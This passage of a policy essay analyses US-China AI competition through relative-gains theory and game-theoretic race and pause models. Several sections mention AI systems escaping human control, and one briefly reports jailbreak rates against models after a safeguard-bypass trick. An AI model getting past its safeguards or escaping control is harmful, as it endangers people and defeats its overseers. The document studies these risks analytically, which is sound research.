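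Other scholars blamed failed cooperation mainly on the fear of cheating, which inspectors can reduce. Waltz's worry about relative gains would remain even if both sides kept every promise.

### Grieco's formula

In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco put the idea into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own payoff, W is its rival's, and k is how sensitive the state is to the gap between them. U is how much the state values the outcome once it has taken that gap into account. (This W has nothing to do with the W in models of AI races, which stands for the winner's advantage, or how much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely.)

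Without a deal, two states each get 1. With a deal, one gets 3 and its rival gets 5. If the first state subtracts k times the gap from its own payoff, it values the deal at 3 − 2k. Without a deal there is no gap, so that outcome is worth 1, and the state accepts the deal only if k is below 1. At k = 0.5 the deal is worth 2. At k = 2 it is worth −1, so the state turns down a deal that would triple its own payoff.

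The rival could save the deal by handing over 1, which would leave both with 4 and make k irrelevant. Grieco expected states to look for balanced bargains like this, so relative gains should block a deal only when nobody can even out the split. That is hard in AI because neither side knows in advance what the other will learn from shared research, and neither can take the knowledge back.

### How distrust of a rival's norms raises k

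Grieco thought that k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, was always above zero, even between allies. He expected it to be higher if the partner had been an enemy, if the issue affected security, or if the partner could easily turn its gains into power elsewhere. According to The Open University's *China and the USA*, many realists expect relative gains to matter most with a powerful and antagonistic rival.

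A rival's rules for automated decisions can also raise k. Suppose that if the rival's ships ever fired on the first navy, on purpose or by mistake, the first navy would lose 2 for every unit by which the rival had pulled ahead. Then k is twice the chance of that happening. If the rival requires an officer's approval for each shot, the first navy might put the chance at 20 percent, which makes k 0.4 and the deal worth 2.2. If the rival lets its software fire, the first navy might put the chance at 60 percent. The payoffs in the deal are the same, but k is then 1.2, the deal is worth only 0.6, and the first navy does better without it.

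A rival's loose rules make its gains more dangerous only when its machines could use those gains. Better targeting software is more dangerous in a navy with loose rules, but a better malaria drug isn't.

China has its own reasons to distrust the United States. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) warn that if Washington pursues AI mainly for military supremacy and to stir up dissent inside China, Beijing will be more likely to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, and could respond by cutting corners on safety or even going to war. They want American leaders to assure Beijing that the United States doesn't intend to destabilise China. That might lower China's k a little, but Beijing has as much reason as anyone to doubt such assurances.

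### Snidal's reply: other states matter too

In 1991 Duncan Snidal argued that relative gains matter much less once there are more than a few states. If there are only two, one's relative gain is the other's loss, but if there are many, two states that cooperate both pull ahead of the rest. A state that refuses to cooperate because its partner would gain more falls behind those that do.

In Grieco's formula, this happens quickly if the state compares itself with the average of all other states. If a third state takes no part in the deal and stays at 1, the average payoff of the other two states is 3, the same as the first state's, so the gap disappears and k no longer matters. With a fourth state at 1, the average falls to about 2.3. The deal then improves the first state's relative position, and a higher k makes the deal more attractive.

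But a simple average gives every state equal weight, and Washington worries more about China than about Portugal. If the rival accounts for 80 percent of a state's concern, the weighted average is 4.2 and the state accepts if k is below about 1.7, which is only slightly easier to meet than the original limit of 1.

Segal's estimates of computing power give rough weights for AI. The United States has 75 percent of the total and China has 15 percent, so China has 60 percent of what the United States doesn't have, and the United States has 88 percent of what China doesn't have. With those weights, Washington would accept the smaller share of the deal at any k below 5, but Beijing only at a k below about 1.3. Much of the remaining computing power belongs to American allies, so Beijing might worry even more than this suggests.

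Snidal's reply is therefore weak at the frontier of AI, where two states dominate. It is much stronger for cheap drones, which dozens of countries can make, and for agreements among middle powers. If Japan and South Korea share their methods for testing military AI, each improves its position against several larger neighbours, even if one benefits more.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), an exchange among the three scholars, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid confronting the realist argument.

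### Powell's reply: it depends on the cost of force

Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, doubted that states have a fixed dislike of seeing others gain. In his model, states care only about their own payoffs, but a rival that can use its gains in a war may threaten those payoffs. Whether the rival would use its gains this way depends on how much fighting costs.

If k is zero, the same deal leaves the two states with 3 and 5, or 8 in total. Suppose the richer state could now attack with a 90 percent chance of taking everything, and that war costs each side 1. Attacking is worth 6.2 to the richer state (0.9 × 8 − 1), more than the 5 it already has, so it attacks. The poorer state can expect −0.2 and should have refused the deal. If war costs each side 3 instead, attacking is worth only 4.2, so the richer state stays at peace, the poorer one keeps its 3, and the deal goes ahead.

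An observer might conclude that the poorer state cared a great deal about relative gains in one case and not at all in the other, though its preferences were the same in both.

The effect of AI on relative gains therefore depends partly on whether a lead reduces the losses a state expects from using force. It probably does in hacking, since an attack risks no soldiers and the victim may struggle to prove who did it. Drones also let a state fight with fewer casualties. But attacking a nuclear power that can still retaliate remains very dangerous, even for a state that leads in AI. If Powell is right, the United States and China should guard their hacking and targeting tools closely and worry much less about each other's progress in medicine. A state without nuclear weapons has more to fear, because drones could let a neighbour invade with losses it is willing to accept.

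Loose norms could make force either less or more harmful to the state that uses it. A government that lets machines fight may lose fewer soldiers, but it also runs a greater risk of starting a larger war than it wanted.

States also have to consider how damaging a future war would be. A government that expects superintelligence to defeat nuclear retaliation one day may refuse to share anything that would help its rival build it, even though war today would be ruinous. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons states care about relative gains. One such reason may be dependence on a supplier, since a supplier can pressure a customer without using force.

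### Sharing safety research

American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the main foreign partner of Americans writing about AI safety, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-authors. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks of such collaboration: it could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than one's own country, reveal national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm.

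Grieco's formula applies most directly to the danger that cooperation will help the rival more than the state itself. If joint research improves both sides' AI equally, V and W rise by the same amount and the gap between them stays the same. The leader may still object, but only because it hoped to make the advance alone.

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and shared protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations.

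| Area | Example | What could go wrong | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security, or a hidden flaw lets one side fake compliance | Easier |
| Shared protocols | A common standard for reporting AI accidents | A state shapes the standard to favour its own firms | Easier |
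| Infrastructure | A computing cluster for joint safety research | The rival uses the cluster or its software to build dangerous systems | Harder |
| Evaluations | Testing how well a model can hack | The rival learns how to get more out of its own models, or learns about the networks in the test | Harder |

The details of a project can matter more than its category. Testing a model for dangerous abilities involves trying to get its best performance, and techniques that work in the test may work just as well in a weapon. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built that instruction into their products. But rivals could test models for false or biased answers without giving away much.

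Rivals can decide in advance what verification will let each of them see. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly over one another's territory with sensors of a fixed resolution. But these limits did not keep the two main rivals in the treaty. The United States left in 2020 and Russia a year later.

The best precedent for giving safety technology to an enemy is the United States' decision in the early 1960s to share basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These devices prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early ones were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons, and a Soviet accident could have killed Americans. Few methods for making AI safe are so easy to separate from the AI itself. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback,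 which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models both safer and more useful.

### When a disaster would hit both sides

A disaster that hurts both states equally takes the same amount from V and W. The gap between them doesn't change, so k has no effect on how much either state would give to prevent it.

This can reverse a decision. Suppose the leader could give its rival a safety method that would also make the rival's AI more capable, a gain of 2 for the rival and nothing for the leader. The leader values this at −2k and refuses however small k is. Now suppose the method would also cut the chance of a shared disaster, in which each side would lose 50, from 15 percent to 5 percent. Each side then gains another 5. Sharing the method is now worth 5 − 2k to the leader, so it should share unless k is above 2.5.

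The disaster has to hit both sides about equally, though. If it would cost the leader 10 and the rival 30, a leader with a k above 0.5 would count it as a net gain. An engineered virus or an AI system that escaped everyone's control would probably threaten both countries, but if a rival's automated air defences shot down the rival's own aircraft, some planners on the other side might be pleased.

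Brundage and Werner think American and Chinese interests coincide in extreme cases, since neither country wants humanity to die out, but conflict in less extreme ones over who gains more power. Even in the extreme cases, each government would prefer that the other bear the burden of the precautions.

Qi Haotian's *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism") (祁, 2025), a Chinese account, puts more weight on whether states can identify a risk. Qi sorts relations over AI by how easily states can do so and how much harm the risk could do. When a risk is grave and easy to identify, he expects rivals to control it together even if they don't trust each other. His main example is the 2024 agreement between Xi and Biden on human control of nuclear weapons. When a risk is grave but hard to identify, as with AI that helps commanders make decisions, he expects them to race. When a risk is small, he expects joint development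 if states can identify it easily, as in farming technology, and expects states to act separately if they can't, as with AI's demand for electricity.

Qi chose his cases to illustrate these categories, so they don't test the theory. Losing control of a powerful AI system would be about as grave as a risk can be, and it is hard to identify in advance. According to the theory, that combination leads to racing. Qi expects rivals to move towards joint control as better technology makes such risks easier to identify. For AI, this would require good evaluations, one of the areas where Bucknall and colleagues think rivals will find it harder to cooperate. The two governments could still run their own tests and compare conclusions without sharing their methods.

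### Trading dual-use technology

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications, so selling it to a rival can make that rival both a better customer and a more dangerous enemy. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models this trade-off with a technological leader and a laggard. The leader decides whether to offer its technology, and the laggard decides whether to accept. Each then divides its resources between guns and butter. If peace holds, each keeps its own butter. If they fight, each gets a share of all the butter in proportion to its guns.

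Neither state in this model cares about the gap for its own sake, yet the leader sometimes refuses to share, much as Powell would expect. Here are the results of the model's equations for a leader with resources of 100:

| Chance of peace | Laggard's resources, before and after the transfer | Leader's expected payoff, before and after | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, then 100 | 53.7, then 50 | Blocks |
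| 50 percent | 10, then 100 | 68.1, then 75 | Shares |
| None | 25, then 100 | 38.2, then 50 | Shares |
| None | 25, then 50 | 38.2, then 37.5 | Blocks |

A very poor laggard that expects a fight puts all its resources into arms, because it has little to lose and a lot to take. A small improvement in its technology mostly lets it produce more arms. A laggard that catches up completely also produces a lot of consumer goods, which makes the leader better off even though the two may fight over them. Camacho and colleagues conclude that leaders are more likely to block a technology transfer when the gap is wide, conflict is likely and the laggard can absorb only part of the technology. Some poor countries could therefore stay poor because a richer country fears them and withholds its technology.

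Patents filed across borders between 1995 and 2018 fit this pattern. Fewer patents went from leaders to laggards than between other pairs of countries when one state had imposed sanctions on the other, when the gap between them was wide, or when the laggard was less able to absorb technology. However, a foreign patent is only a rough sign that know-how has moved, and sanctions may discourage companies from filing patents for reasons unrelated to military concerns.

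China trails the United States by months and has plenty of skilled engineers, and in this model both facts favour sharing. The likelihood of conflict counts against sharing, and the US government seems to give that more weight, since it restricts chip sales to China while approving them for Gulf states that are much further behind. But the model also leaves out any benefit from being the first to build a transformative technology.

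*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), a preliminary draft, adds such a prize. In its model, the leader regularly shares its older discoveries, and in return the laggard stops doing research that could lead to "transformative AI". If either side breaks the deal, they race. Under the deal, the laggard gets useful technology without paying to develop it, and the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

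Whether such a deal is possible depends on the size of the gap. When ordinary advances in AI bring only small benefits, a laggard far enough behind will give up anyway. When the benefits are larger, a deal sometimes requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In one worked case, the two sides make a deal only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. A laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it might win, and a leader three discoveries ahead prefers to race because it has little to fear.

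Stafford and Trager find that sharing technology can persuade a laggard to stop racing when paying it would not. The laggard knows that the leader would stop paying once it was far enough ahead. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. The bargain resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

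However, the trailing state in this bargain has to let its rival reach transformative AI first. A government that distrusts the leader's rules about what AI may do would give up its best chance of defending itself in exchange for outdated technology.

### Sharing the models

The United States could give China a copy of an AI model and still have the model itself, unlike a missile, and copying it costs almost nothing. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that this offers a way out of the race. If whoever was ahead always shared its best model, nobody could gain a decisive military advantage from having it. Both countries would also keep the civilian benefits, which they would lose if they agreed not to build powerful AI at all.

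A leading country that cares about relative gains still loses something by sharing. If it gets a benefit of 10 from its AI and its rival gets 7, it values the outcome at 10 + 3k, where k is the weight it puts on each point of its lead. After sharing, both get 10, so the leader loses 3k.

If neither country knew which would lead and each had an even chance, each could expect 8.5 without sharing (the average of 10 + 3k and 7 − 3k) and 10 with it, whatever the value of k. But a country that put its own chance of leading at 90 percent would agree to share only if k were below one-eighth. Given the American record at the frontier, Washington probably puts its chance much closer to 90 percent than to 50.

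A promise to share is also easy to break, because a government could secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose that the two countries merge two of their top companies, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a joint laboratory with more money, talent and computing power than any other. As long as the laboratory stayed ahead, each country would know that it had access to the best AI. Both governments would still have to watch for secret projects, and an intelligence service that suspected one would have a strong argument for its own country to start another.

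The joint laboratory would also bring back a problem that free copying seemed to solve, that one country's gain is the other's loss. Running many copies takes chips, and one side's chips are not available to the other, so Goldstein and Salib want the two countries to divide the computing power for running models about equally. By Segal's figures, an equal division of the two countries' computing power would require the United States to give up 40 percent of what it has. A Congress that restricts chip sales to China would be unlikely to approve that.

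Some Chinese companies already give their models away. When Moonshot publishes a model such as Kimi K3, American firms can use it but gain little because they already have strong models. Developers in countries without good models gain much more, and some may come to rely on Chinese models instead of American ones. Sharing with everyone can therefore improve a follower's position against the leader, which fits Snidal's point about third states.

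The joint laboratory would train one base model and then adapt it into American and Chinese versions, each suited to its country's politics and values. The first navy in the strait would still have as much reason to fear its rival's rules, even though it would no longer have to fear its rival's lead.

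## Racing to catch up or stay ahead

A state that doesn't trust its rival to share advanced AI can try to build it first. In most formal models, a state races when it accepts a higher chance of disaster in exchange for speed, perhaps by cutting its tests short or deploying a system that its developers don't yet know how to control. A government can spend heavily on chips and research without taking that risk, but the risk becomes difficult to avoid when a rival is close behind.

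### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner's chapter in *Situational Awareness* is probably the best-known argument that the United States must win. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes a related argument through two scenarios. In the better one, Washington has cut off China's remaining access to American chips and models, and American AI leads by 12 to 24 months. In the worse one, Washington has done little, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China puts them to use faster. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it expects a contest with no finish line. It wants a lead large enough that nobody has to cut corners.

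The two works share five premises:

1. Losing the lead to an authoritarian state would be disastrous.
2. China will compete hard for advanced AI whatever the United States does.
3. The right policies now can secure a large lead.
4. A large lead makes AI safer, because the leader can afford to slow down.
5. A large lead also offers the best chance of an agreement with China.

To show how bad losing could be, Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 deaths, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 for Iraq. The comparison is limited because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition had spent years building its equipment and training with it. Anthropic expects a state to field new AI capabilities "in weeks, not years", which is plausible for hacking tools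 but much less plausible for anything that must be made in a factory.

Anthropic's argument about repression is stronger. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance, arrests and shootings, and those people sometimes refuse. If machines can take over these jobs, a ruler no longer needs their consent. The fear is as much about a rival's norms for automated decisions as about its capability.

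The evidence is mixed on whether China will race to build advanced AI regardless of what the United States does. Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to "wake up" to AGI, steal American algorithms and outbuild the United States. China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the whole American grid has. Two years later, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. That could change, and an American sprint to superintelligence is one of the most likely causes.

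A lead of 12 to 24 months would be roughly two to three times the recent average of seven months. Anthropic thinks an advantage in chips makes this possible, citing an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. But two months after the paper appeared, Kimi K3 beat leading American models in a set of coding tests. Anthropic could fairly reply that distillation and rented American chips help Chinese developers keep up, and that Washington had not yet blocked either.

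Aschenbrenner suggests that a leader could use its lead to improve safety. For example, it might delay for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that it can control its systems. This would reduce a seven-month lead to one month and a two-year lead to eighteen months. But the leader doesn't have to use its lead this way, and American companies also have to worry about competing with one another.

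Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. CAISI found that when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, one DeepSeek model obeyed 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are good evidence about misuse, but they provide little evidence about which country would be better at keeping control of a superintelligence, since nobody has had to do it.

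Aschenbrenner would wait to seek an agreement with China until America was clearly going to win the race, then promise non-interference and a share of the benefits if China accepted limits. He compares this to how the United States built the nuclear non-proliferation regime. But the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control while America had a nuclear monopoly, and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, when it had thousands of warheads.

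Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both stand to gain if governments accept their argument. Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund that bets on advanced AI. Anthropic sells closed models in competition with cheap Chinese ones, and it asks Washington to stop Chinese firms from renting advanced chips abroad, to deter distillation and to promote exports of American AI. These measures would hurt its competitors or help its sales. These interests are a reason to check both parties' facts carefully, but they don't make the premises false.

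### How enmity and information affect the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that most later ones build on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working as intended and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

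A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A government that fears how its rival would let machines use force will have a higher e than one that only wants the profits.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each chooses

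s = μ ÷ (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, and μ is how widely capability can vary, compared with what a team can gain by neglecting safety. With two teams and μ = 1, full enmity gives a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Halving the enmity removes the danger altogether. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80 percent at full enmity and 60 percent at half.

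Information often makes matters worse. These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give for two teams when μ = 1:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Better intelligence about a rival's AI may not calm a race. A team that knows it is weak gambles because caution would mean certain defeat, and a team that knows its rival is just behind cuts corners to stay ahead.

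Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that the result depends on luck. In the earlier model, the highest score always wins, but in theirs the weaker side sometimes wins. They call a race decisive if a small advantage makes victory much more likely. Suppose a state gains 0.1 in performance over an equal rival by neglecting safety. At a decisiveness of 5, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 62 percent. At 20, it rises to 88 percent, which makes neglecting safety much more tempting.

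More decisive races are therefore usually more dangerous. Unless a race is very decisive, states are safer when both know who is ahead and by how much, because those that learn they are far apart compete less hard. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 long-range missiles to its own 40. The case shows that a mistaken fear of being behind can drive a race, though it is weaker evidence that the race made American missiles less safe.

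If these models are right, advocates of racing raise the risk when they persuade governments that a few months' lead will be decisive, because governments act on how decisive they believe the race to be. But if a few months' lead really would be decisive, playing it down would leave the more careful state exposed.

### When the state that is behind cuts corners

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that whether danger is greatest when two rivals are level depends on how hostile they are and how capable the weaker one is. If hostility is moderate or the laggard is far behind, the laggard doesn't deploy a risky technology unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the laggard is fairly close, it deploys the technology even while behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

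A simplified example shows how a lagging state's willingness to deploy an unsafe AI system depends on how far behind it is. Suppose the state counts a disaster as a loss of 1 and defeat as a loss of e. If it waits, its rival will win, and its loss will be e. If it deploys an unsafe system today, it has a 30 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 60 percent chance of defeat, so its average loss is 0.1 + 0.6e. It therefore deploys if e is above 0.25. If its system were so backward that it had only a 5 percent chance of winning, with the same risk of disaster, it would deploy only if e were above 0.67. If it had caught up, it could wait for a safer version, because it would have a fair chance of winning with that.

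Making a technology safer can also increase the total risk. Suppose the laggard has an e of 0.2, so it doesn't deploy the system with a 10 percent risk. Researchers then reduce the risk to 2 percent, which lowers the threshold for deploying to an e of about 0.06. The laggard now deploys the system, and the total risk rises from zero to 2 percent. Safety research helps when states would deploy the system anyway, which is more likely between bitter rivals than mild ones.

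These results weaken the claim that a larger lead is always safer. If the American lead grew from four months to nine, China might fall just far enough behind to be desperate while its systems were still good enough to gamble on. A lead of several years might discourage it from gambling. Nobody knows where the dangerous range begins or ends.

### A worked example: when two states would pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a state would pause work on superintelligence purely out of self-interest. Each of two states chooses to race or pause. A state that pauses gives up speed to make its AI completely safe. It can still win, so a joint pause is more like a slow, careful contest than a permanent ban.

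Four quantities matter:

- The winner's advantage, W, is how much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, C, applies to both states whoever causes the disaster. A disaster is worth −C.
- The safety level, s, is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races.
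- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how much luck affects who wins. At σ = 0.1, a state that races against an equal rival that has paused wins 82 percent of the time.

A rival's norms affect both W and s. W is higher if the rival would let its machines fire on ships or police a conquered population without human approval, because losing to it would be worse. The rival's s is lower if it deploys AI with few checks.

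Here is what one of two equally capable states can expect if W = 1:

| | C = 1 | C = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.13 |

The 0.45, for instance, is the 82 percent chance of winning the race multiplied by the value of winning, which is only 0.85 − (0.15 × 2) = 0.55. At C = 1, the state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both paused, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. C = 2 is a trust dilemma, because the state does better by pausing if its rival pauses.

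The change comes at C = 1.6. With the appendix's formulas rearranged slightly, a state goes along with a joint pause if

C ≥ W ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × L − 1

and pauses even if its rival races if

C ≥ s × W ÷ (1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × L − 1

where exp is the exponential function, B is (1 − s) ÷ σ, or 1.5 here, and L is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, or 0.5 for equals. The first line gives 1 ÷ 0.15 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.59. The second gives 8.86. If W is 0.5 instead of 1, these thresholds fall to 0.3 and 3.9.

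If losing the race means losing everything, a joint pause is stable only if a government regards loss of control as considerably worse than defeat, and the government would pause alone only if it regards loss of control as enormously worse. A government that considers defeat and loss of control equally bad (W = 1 and C = 0) races.

A stable pause can still be hard to reach. At W = 1 and C = 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79 percent sure that its rival will too. If W falls to 0.5, that threshold drops to 20 percent. Reassuring a rival about what would happen if it lost could therefore do more to bring about a pause than a lot of monitoring.

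The effect of the safety level is less obvious. The same formulas, with equal states and W = 1, give these thresholds:

| Chance that a racing state keeps control if it wins | C needed for a joint pause | C needed to pause alone |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 85% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 70% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

When a race would be more reckless, both sides have more reason to avoid it together, but each has less reason to hold back alone, because a reckless rival also moves fast. A joint pause is harder to sustain if the race would be careful, much as safety research could backfire in the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe.

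Roussel and colleagues give both states the same safety level when they race, but their payoff formula also works if the levels differ. Suppose C = 2, W = 1, and the rival races with only a 70 percent chance of keeping control. The other state's expected payoff is −0.39 if it races with its usual 85 percent chance, −0.52 if it pauses, and −0.25 if it lowers its standards to the rival's 70 percent, which makes matching the rival the best of the three options.

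Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly find that a democracy takes less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, so a state that enters a race to defend its own standards can end up lowering them. They assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, as some research on wartime casualties suggests.

### How a gap changes the result

Suppose W = 1 and C = 2 again, but one state is ahead by 0.2, so it would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. The leader's threshold for pausing alone falls to 1.35, so it pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard's threshold for a joint pause rises to 3.56, so it races whatever the leader does. With the leader pausing, the laggard has a 38 percent chance of winning if it races and only 12 percent if it pauses. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion".

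The size of the gap matters a great deal:

| Leader's advantage | What the two states do | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | 0 or 15% |
| 0.1 | Both race | 15% |
| 0.2 | The leader pauses and the laggard races | 6% |
| 0.5 | The leader pauses and the laggard races | 0.4% |

With these values, a small lead is the worst position. The laggard races because it is too unlikely to win if both sides are careful, and the leader isn't far enough ahead to stay careful while the laggard races. The risk falls as the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.5, which gives some support to Anthropic's argument for a much larger lead. In the model, two equal states that trusted each other would also avoid the risk entirely. But the model's gap has no units, so no one can tell whether a seven-month lead is closer to 0.1 or 0.5.

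The leader could also make losing less frightening. With a gap of 0.2 and C = 2, the laggard would pause if W were below about 0.66, which means China would have to believe that coming second would still leave it with at least a third of what it would gain by winning. Aschenbrenner's proposed offer of non-interference and shared benefits is meant to give China that assurance. But America would make the offer only once the race was nearly over, when China would already have taken its gamble and America would have the least reason to keep its word.

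Several assumptions favour a pause. One is that a state that pauses builds perfectly safe AI, which no amount of extra testing could guarantee. Another is that both governments agree on C. If they were equally capable but Washington thought C was 3 and Beijing thought it was 1, Beijing would race. Washington would then race too, because it would pause alone only if it thought C was above 8.9. The 15 percent risk is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. The game is also played only once, and neither state can see what its rival is doing and respond.

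Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, so a pause may be closer than critics think. They cite public opinion, warnings by scientists, and government actions such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so it is poor evidence of a lasting trend. Polls measure public worry, which doesn't show whether leaders would give up a lead. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so some advocates of pausing also have a stake in the debate.

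### Whether a shared disaster deters anyone

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a bad enough disaster eventually makes everyone stop, but David Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that no disaster is bad enough to do this. He considers two states that could both deploy AGI soon. The leader pays for the investment and takes the prize if the AI works, while the follower gets little or nothing. If the AI goes wrong, both suffer the same disaster.

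Suppose the prize is worth 10, the investment costs 1, the AI has an 85 percent chance of being safe, and a disaster would do harm D. Deploying first is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15D − 1, or 7.5 − 0.15D. Following is worth −0.15D, so deploying first is better by 7.5 whatever the value of D. If D is 100, the leader expects to lose 7.5 and the follower 15, so each state rushes to deploy even though it expects to end up worse off than if AGI had never existed. Tan calls this the "suicide region", and it gets larger as D rises.

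Distrust of the rival's standards strengthens the incentive to deploy first. If a state thinks its rival's AI would have only a 75 percent chance of being safe, its loss from following rises from 15 to 25, and the advantage of deploying first rises from 7.5 to 17.5. A larger D now affects the decision by making the state hurry. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium". Both governments can feel it at the same time, since each can sincerely believe it is the careful one. Anthropic's comparison of Chinese and American safety testing is an argument of this type.

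Tan's conclusion differs from that of Roussel and colleagues mainly because their models differ on what happens when a state holds back. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway, at the same risk, so holding back prevents nothing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the rival may pause too, which prevents the disaster. Even if the rival doesn't pause, the state still wins safely 18 percent of the time, which lowers the chance of disaster from 15 to 12 percent. That small reduction is worth having if C is large enough.

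Tan contrasts his work with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) that models an earlier stage of the race. In it, two countries choose between ordinary and accelerated development before either knows what the other will do. One of them is certain to develop AGI, and accelerating means neglecting safety. If being first is worth more than the added risk, both accelerate. If the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Tan starts with the race already under way and assumes the rival is going ahead.

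An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, shows how both conclusions can fit in one game. There, a joint pause means that nobody builds superintelligence. If the rival builds it, the cost of doom is the same whether or not one's own state builds it too, so racing is better, just as Tan finds. If the rival doesn't build it, racing alone is a bad bet whenever the chance of doom is above

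value of winning ÷ (value of winning + cost of doom)

This threshold is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if doom is only as bad as winning is good. It doesn't depend on how bad losing to the rival would be, because nobody has lost after a joint pause. How bad losing would be matters so much to Roussel and colleagues because, in their version of a joint pause, the two sides keep competing carefully and one still loses.

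Governments that discuss a "pause" need to say whether they mean a ban on superintelligence or slower development by everyone. If they only slow down, each side still fears losing the race. A ban removes that fear while it lasts, but it also gives up the benefits of superintelligence, and a side that thinks the danger is small has a reason to cheat.

Tan says his result is consistent with the acceleration of 2024 and 2025, which came as experts were warning of extinction. But the acceleration fits at least as well with leaders not believing the warnings. His strongest assumption is that the follower gets almost nothing. If the two states would share the prize equally, each would get 4.25 from safe AI in the example above, whoever deployed it, and the leader would be worse off by the 1 it had invested, so neither would hurry. The evidence that a lead is hard to turn into domination suggests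 that the follower's share is usually well above zero, at least for a nuclear power, though in a crisis the follower will act on what it believes its share will be.

Better information about a rival's progress could help early on and hurt later. A state that can see its rival is years from deploying AGI has time to be careful, but if it sees that the rival will succeed next month, it may deploy whatever it has. Aschenbrenner similarly thinks treaties would collapse because either side could break out and win within months. But in another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that accounting for risks that accumulate on the way to AGI, such as misuse and proliferation, could create conditions for cooperation.

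### What people and language models do in similar games

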